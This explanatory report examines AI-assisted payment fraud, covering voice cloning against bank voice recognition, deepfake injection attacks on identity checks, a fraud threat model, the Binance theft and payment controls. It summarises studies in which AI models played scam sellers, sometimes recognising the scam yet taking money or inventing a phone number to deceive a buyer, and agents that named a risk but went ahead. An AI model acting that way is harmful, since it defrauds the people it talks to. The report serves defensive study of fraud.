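Voice recognition in telephone banking compares the caller with a voiceprint, a numerical description of the customer's voice. Cloning systems work from a similar description, so a clone imitates what the bank measures. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. A BBC reporter did the same at Santander and Halifax in November 2024. Both used their own accounts and knew their own personal details, so the tests showed that the attack was possible but not how often a thief would succeed.

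British loss figures don't show that thieves widely use cloned voices to get past banks' voice recognition. Criminals stole £7.9 million through telephone banking in 2025, 53% less than in 2024 and the lowest amount on record. UK Finance calls voice recognition an effective tool in telephone banking, but adds that customers are using the service less. Thieves may also prefer other routes. Mobile banking fraud rose by 21% to 25,180 cases in 2025, compared with 2,904 cases for telephone banking. The figures are therefore better evidence that few criminals tried voice cloning than that voice recognition can withstand a good clone.

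A remote identity check does a similar job when someone opens an account. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the two faces and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. A criminal can try to fool the camera with a picture or a mask, or replace the camera's signal with a prepared video (an "injection attack"). In a foreword to UK Finance's report, staff of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that fraudsters use deepfakes and injected selfies when opening accounts. They don't say how often this works, and their companies sell fraud detection. But criminals do try this, as the Hong Kong gang did when it applied for loans with swapped faces.

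Scores for software that looks for traces of AI generation depend heavily on the fakes used to test it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with older test sets, the standard accuracy score of the leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial products did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. Those fakes are now two years old, and both detectors and the people who make fakes have since had newer examples to learn from.

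### Which controls a better imitation would defeat

The table starts with the controls that depend least on how convincing the imitation is.

| Control | Would a perfect imitation defeat it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing and recovery | No, once someone has discovered the fraud | The money may already be gone |
| Monitoring of receiving accounts | No | New or borrowed accounts can look normal |
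| Payee name check | Not directly | Matching names, and payers who ignore warnings |
| Payment delay | Partly, because a convinced customer may insist | The bank has only days to find out the truth |
| Remote identity check | Largely, unless the document or device gives the criminal away | Injected video |
| Voice recognition | Almost entirely, unless the bank also checks something else | Recordings of the customer are often public |
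| Deepfake detector | Yes, by definition | New methods of generation |

A control's place in the table doesn't show how much money it saves. Recovery depends least on the imitation, yet British firms get back only about a sixth of the money lost. Voice recognition may still stop thieves who don't have a voice clone.

The controls also depend on one another. A gang that can pass a selfie check with a stranger's identity can open an account in that person's name and send the victim an invoice under the same name, and the payee check will show a match. A bank can limit the damage by capping what a new account may receive or pay out in its first weeks. The cap works even if the selfie was a perfect fake, and it forces the gang to find more accounts to take the same amount of money.

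## Threat models that do not assume general intelligence

A company that requires callbacks, or a bank that holds suspicious payments, makes assumptions about the attacker. Security specialists spell out such assumptions in a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they can do, what they target, and what would stop them. Many discussions of AI risk concern general intelligence, meaning a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, but a threat model for payment fraud does not have to assume such a system.

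| Question | Answer for payment fraud |
|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A gang, or one person who buys services from other criminals |
| With what abilities? | The five narrow capabilities and ordinary criminal means, such as lookalike email addresses and money mules |
| Against what? | Someone who can send money or grant access, and anyone whose approval that person needs |
| What would stop them? | Confirmation through an independent channel, a bank that holds or freezes the payment, or a victim who refuses |

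This threat model covers criminals who already know how to commit fraud and want to do it more cheaply or convincingly, not beginners who would need AI to teach them.

### The sufficiency argument

The case for taking such a threat model seriously now has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary criminals or limited tools can carry out every step of the fraud.
2. The tools are cheap, and criminals already use them.
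3. The remaining obstacles, such as finding accounts to receive the money, do not take general intelligence to overcome.
4. Large losses from AI-assisted fraud therefore do not have to wait for general intelligence.

Premise 1 has the best support, since Rimasauskas took about $120 million without any known use of AI. The gang that deceived Arup's employee completed the whole chain of steps with a prepared video, although a chain of easy steps can be hard to complete. Premise 2 is more true of some tools than others. Workers in scam compounds use chatbots every day, and software can write personalised emails for a few cents each, but there is no public case of an identified person losing money to an automated caller. Premise 3 is plausible because gangs recruited mules and paid launderers long before they had language models.

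Criminals have certainly used AI in frauds that caused large losses. It is much less clear whether AI has caused large losses that would not otherwise have happened, and business email compromise losses reported to the FBI rose by less than 13% between 2022 and 2025. The argument that narrow AI enables large-scale fraud supports preparing for AI-assisted fraud now, but it can't be used to predict how fast losses will grow.

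### Will a model run the scam itself?

Premise 2 would be stronger if software could continue a conversation until it led to a payment. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether commercially available models would do this if simply asked. Squire works for F-Secure, which sells protection against scams.

In the scam she chose, a seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each of ten models played both seller and buyer, in 30 conversations for each of four kinds of buyer. The seller's instructions were to get the buyer to send money and to discourage collection in person. They did not contain the word "scam" or any attempt to bypass the model's safeguards.

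| Buyer | What would persuade the buyer | Share who paid when the model played along |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Knowing where to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | Delivery within a day or two, on terms that don't change | 87% |
| Cautious | Some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a real person who could be found again | 21% |

Buyers paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Muse Spark stopped and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but it usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which made the theft impossible. Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

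Models sometimes carried out the scam despite recognising it. Models acting as sellers showed signs of recognising the scam in 472 conversations and still took the money in 133 of them. Sonnet, for instance, reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture, even though the furniture did not exist.

The seller's side of the conversation cost under half a cent per payment with four of the models. Suppose real people are far harder to persuade, and only one conversation in 1,000 brings in even $35. If those conversations were as short as the simulated ones, generating the text would still cost less than $5 per payment. The scammer would also need a marketplace account that the platform doesn't close and somewhere to receive the money, and the experiment covered neither.

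### What simulated victims cannot show

The payment rates are almost no evidence of how many people would pay. The seller's instructions were to offer a split payment if the buyer hesitated, and the cautious buyer's instructions listed a split payment among the things that would reassure them. The 92% rate therefore mainly shows that the models followed their instructions.

A simulated buyer also has no money to lose, no relative to ask and no memory of an earlier scam. The buyers were told they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Each model played both sides, so a high payment rate can mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. In one conversation, Muse as seller warned Muse as buyer not to pay. A person would probably have understood this as a warning, but the buyer dismissed it as a prompt injection, a hostile message designed to hijack an AI system, and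 sent the money.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used 18,648 simulated dialogues covering ten types of fraud. A sample that large can measure precisely how models treat each other, but it can't replace a trial with people. Squire accepts that her rates don't apply to humans. Her evidence about the models acting as sellers is stronger, because a model that invents a telephone number for a simulated buyer might well do so for a real one.

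FraudBench, which Wei and colleagues also published in 2026, measures models' tendency to commit fraud in single exchanges with a user. According to Squire, it scores the model's reply, not what happens to a victim. Such a test can detect a fraudulent answer, but it can't show that a seller started a scam and abandoned it three messages later.

### Will a model teach someone to commit fraud?

The UK government's AI Security Institute studied AI models as assistants to human criminals in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with police and policy experts on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two successive requests for each stage. One version of the requests stated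 the criminal purpose and another disguised it. They tested fourteen models, for a total of 20,088 evaluations.

Another model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether a criminal could use the material directly, and "information access" measured whether it went beyond what a web search would probably find.

| Result | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
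| Refusal or generic information (1 or 2) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Substantial help (4 or more), all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Substantial help (4 or more), models with safety training removed | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave fairly little help unless someone made a serious effort to defeat their safeguards. Disguising the purpose raised the average score by about one point. Newer and larger models did not score consistently higher. The most usable material came from a small version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed.

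A persistent criminal can still get usable material when the average success rate is low. If each request had an independent 5.6% chance of producing ready-to-use material, 20 requests would have a 68% chance of producing some. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again. The researchers also relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find, rather than having anyone search. They tested only text, using models that are now at least a year old.

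Their results are consistent with the daily use of chatbots in scam compounds. A worker there already has a script and a supervisor, and mostly needs translations and friendly replies. A request to translate "did you sleep well?" contains no criminal information, so an evaluation of criminal advice would not measure most of this help.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that fraud was already vast before these tools existed, so the conclusion may be true but uninformative about AI. Large totals indeed don't prove that AI caused them. But older frauds make premises 1 and 3 more credible, because they show that criminals can overcome every obstacle without a highly capable machine. And because losses are already so large, even a small percentage increase is a lot of money. If AI added only 5% to the $20.9 billion reported to IC3 for 2025, the increase would exceed $1 billion.

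Another objection is that people still secure the final payment and launder the money. This limits how fast losses can grow, but it doesn't refute the argument, which requires only that people and tools together can carry out large-scale fraud. People probably matter more for securing large payments than small ones. Romance-baiting gangs leave the last stage to specialists, but in Squire's simulation, obtaining a $70 fee usually took three turns and no specialist.

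The word "narrow" is also open to challenge, because a language model that can discuss furniture, mergers and a victim's divorce is a general system. Classifying a fraud by the task the software did only partly answers this objection, because conversation is hard to call a single task. The better reply is that the models don't have to be very capable. The Braunschweig phishing experiment used small models that ran on the researchers' own hardware. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained another small model on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. The model distinguished scam calls from genuine police calls with 98% accuracy, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, and was better at predicting the caller's next line. Predicting a line is easier than persuading someone with it, but the result suggests that these calls follow a script closely enough for a modest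 system to learn. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that such fraud doesn't require general intelligence than the claim that it doesn't require general-purpose software.

The most serious objection to planning defences around today's tools is that capable AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, may soon take over the steps people still do. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) already simulates 28 kinds of online fraud to study how groups of agents might cooperate. An agent that could open accounts, recruit money mules and move money would remove the limits that now slow gangs down. It might also attack the checks, for example by taking over the phone number a clerk uses for callbacks. A company that had planned only for today's tools could then spend its money on the wrong defences.

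A threat model that assumes only narrow AI is best treated as a minimum. It describes capabilities that are already enough to cause large losses, so defences against them are worth having whatever agents can do later. The model should be revised when the evidence changes, and a confirmed theft in which software chose the victim, got the payment and laundered it would be a clear reason to do so.

### The Binance theft and the victim's own AI

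In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than twice the losses from business email compromise that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for all of 2025. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The theft was only partly fraud, because the attackers used deception to break into employees' computers but didn't have to persuade anyone to approve the transfers.

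The table combines two accounts of Binance's own incident report, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected an engineer's computer and learned who his colleagues were | He was trying to install an AI coding tool |
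| September | Posed as recruiters and got a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware | None |
| 20 October | Used his computer to gain control of two wallet developers' machines | They used Binance's internal AI tool |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to make Binance's own signing service send out the money | None |

The September interviews included a video call with a supposed chief executive. Synthetic video would have added little, because the company did not exist. The engineer had no real executive to compare him with, so any confident speaker could have played the part.

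Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said of the other steps, from the fake recruiter to an overly broad permission to deploy software, that "None of it required a model". The attackers may still have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages, but Segal had no inside information about that.

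Others have stressed how AI helps attackers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as blaming AI for the breach, but his quoted remark, that AI makes hacking "so much easier now", is about hacking in general. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to amplify such thefts soon, which could be true even if AI contributed little to this one.

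The public evidence suggests that the victim's AI mattered more, because it is the only AI that either account describes as part of the attack itself. It is unclear how much it mattered, because neither account explains what the attackers did with the tool. They already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have reached his colleagues another way. The tool's access to other machines may also have mattered more than its intelligence, in which case an ordinary program for installing software on colleagues' computers could have been just as useful.

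A much smaller theft better fits the usual idea of an AI-assisted attack. According to OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026), attackers used AI to deceive employees of a cryptocurrency company and took about $100,000. The two cases suggest that the size of a theft depends more on the access attackers gain than on how they gain it, though two cases can't show which method works better.

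AI tools that act for a company or a customer therefore belong among the threat model's targets. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested AI agents that browse the web for a user, and scam websites deceived them in roughly 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the site's language. In 132 of 287 failures, the agent named a risk but went ahead anyway, much as Squire's sellers did. When the researchers added a warning, the agents detected the scam in 276 of those 287 cases. Banks' agents are also targets, and a second benchmark with the name *FraudBench* (2026) tests them against fraudsters who adapt.

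### How institutions treat fraud

*AI Deception* (2023) warned that AI could tailor fraud to individuals and make it easy to scale. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research assessment backed by more than 30 countries, lists scams and fraud among the ways people already misuse AI. It also notes that there is still limited systematic data on how common and serious these harms are.

Fraud gets less attention in the safety frameworks that AI companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. In April 2025 the company removed that category and left persuasion to its usage rules and misuse investigations. The 2025 framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 Anthropic's framework also focused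 on other dangers, mainly weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

Fraud doesn't easily meet a threshold like OpenAI's. Losses reported to IC3 for 2025 totaled about a tenth of $200 billion, and AI-related complaints accounted for only 4.3% of those losses. Leaving fraud out can reasonably be defended, since criminals would still have existing models if a new one were withheld. But a threshold designed for catastrophes excludes harm that builds up through millions of small thefts, however large the total becomes.

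Developers can still measure an ability after removing its category. OpenAI has reported results from MakeMePay, a test in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another that has just received $100. Google DeepMind used a similar test called Money Talks. Both use Squire's kind of setting, a conversation about money, but they measure how persuasive a model is, not whether it will run a known scam.

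AI companies deal with fraud mainly by closing accounts and publishing reports on misuse. Mai and colleagues cite 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of criminals using AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. Such reports prove that criminals use the products, but not how many do, because they cover only the accounts that the company caught and chose to write about.

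Large companies in other industries now tell investors about the risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes the National Bank of Canada's 2025 annual report, which lists synthetic identities, deepfake impersonation and automated phishing. A company may mention a risk to protect itself from later complaints, so these statements are better evidence of concern than of losses.

### Limiting models or strengthening payments

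There are two broad ways to respond to this threat. AI companies can make their models less useful to criminals, and banks, payment companies and employers can make it harder to turn a successful deception into money.

Safeguards change how models behave. In Squire's experiment, Opus took the buyer's money in 25 of 120 conversations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 104. If every model behaved like Opus, a scammer would earn about a quarter as much from the same buyers. But a scammer can choose the model, so one competent model that complies is enough. Developers also can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. A filter strict enough to block every friendly message or translation a scammer might want would also block many honest ones.

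Limits are likely to work better where criminals depend on a hosted service, because the provider can see many conversations from one account and close the account. They could also matter more for agents that run a fraud from start to finish, since a request to do that is easier to recognise than a request for a translation.

A payment control works whether the message came from a person, a small model or a very capable agent, but the right control depends on the size of the payment. Although a callback makes sense before a €48,000 transfer, nobody will investigate a $70 delivery fee. A marketplace could instead hold the fee until the buyer confirms that the furniture has arrived, which would defeat Squire's scam however convincing the seller was.

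Binance needed a different kind of control. Its staff learned of the first large transfers, worth almost $400 million, before another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left. According to Greig, the company lost valuable time working out how to revoke access. An hourly limit on how much the signing service could send, and a rehearsed way to shut it down, might have saved much of the money even if no one had identified the attackers or their tools.

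Payment controls slow down honest customers and leave gaps where money moves in cash or cryptocurrency, so limits on models are still useful. The two kinds of control can also support each other. A model that collects money for a scammer has to tell the victim where to send it, and Squire's sellers had payment details in their instructions. An AI company that discovers such a scheme could close the scammer's account and give the payment details to the payment company, which could then freeze the money.
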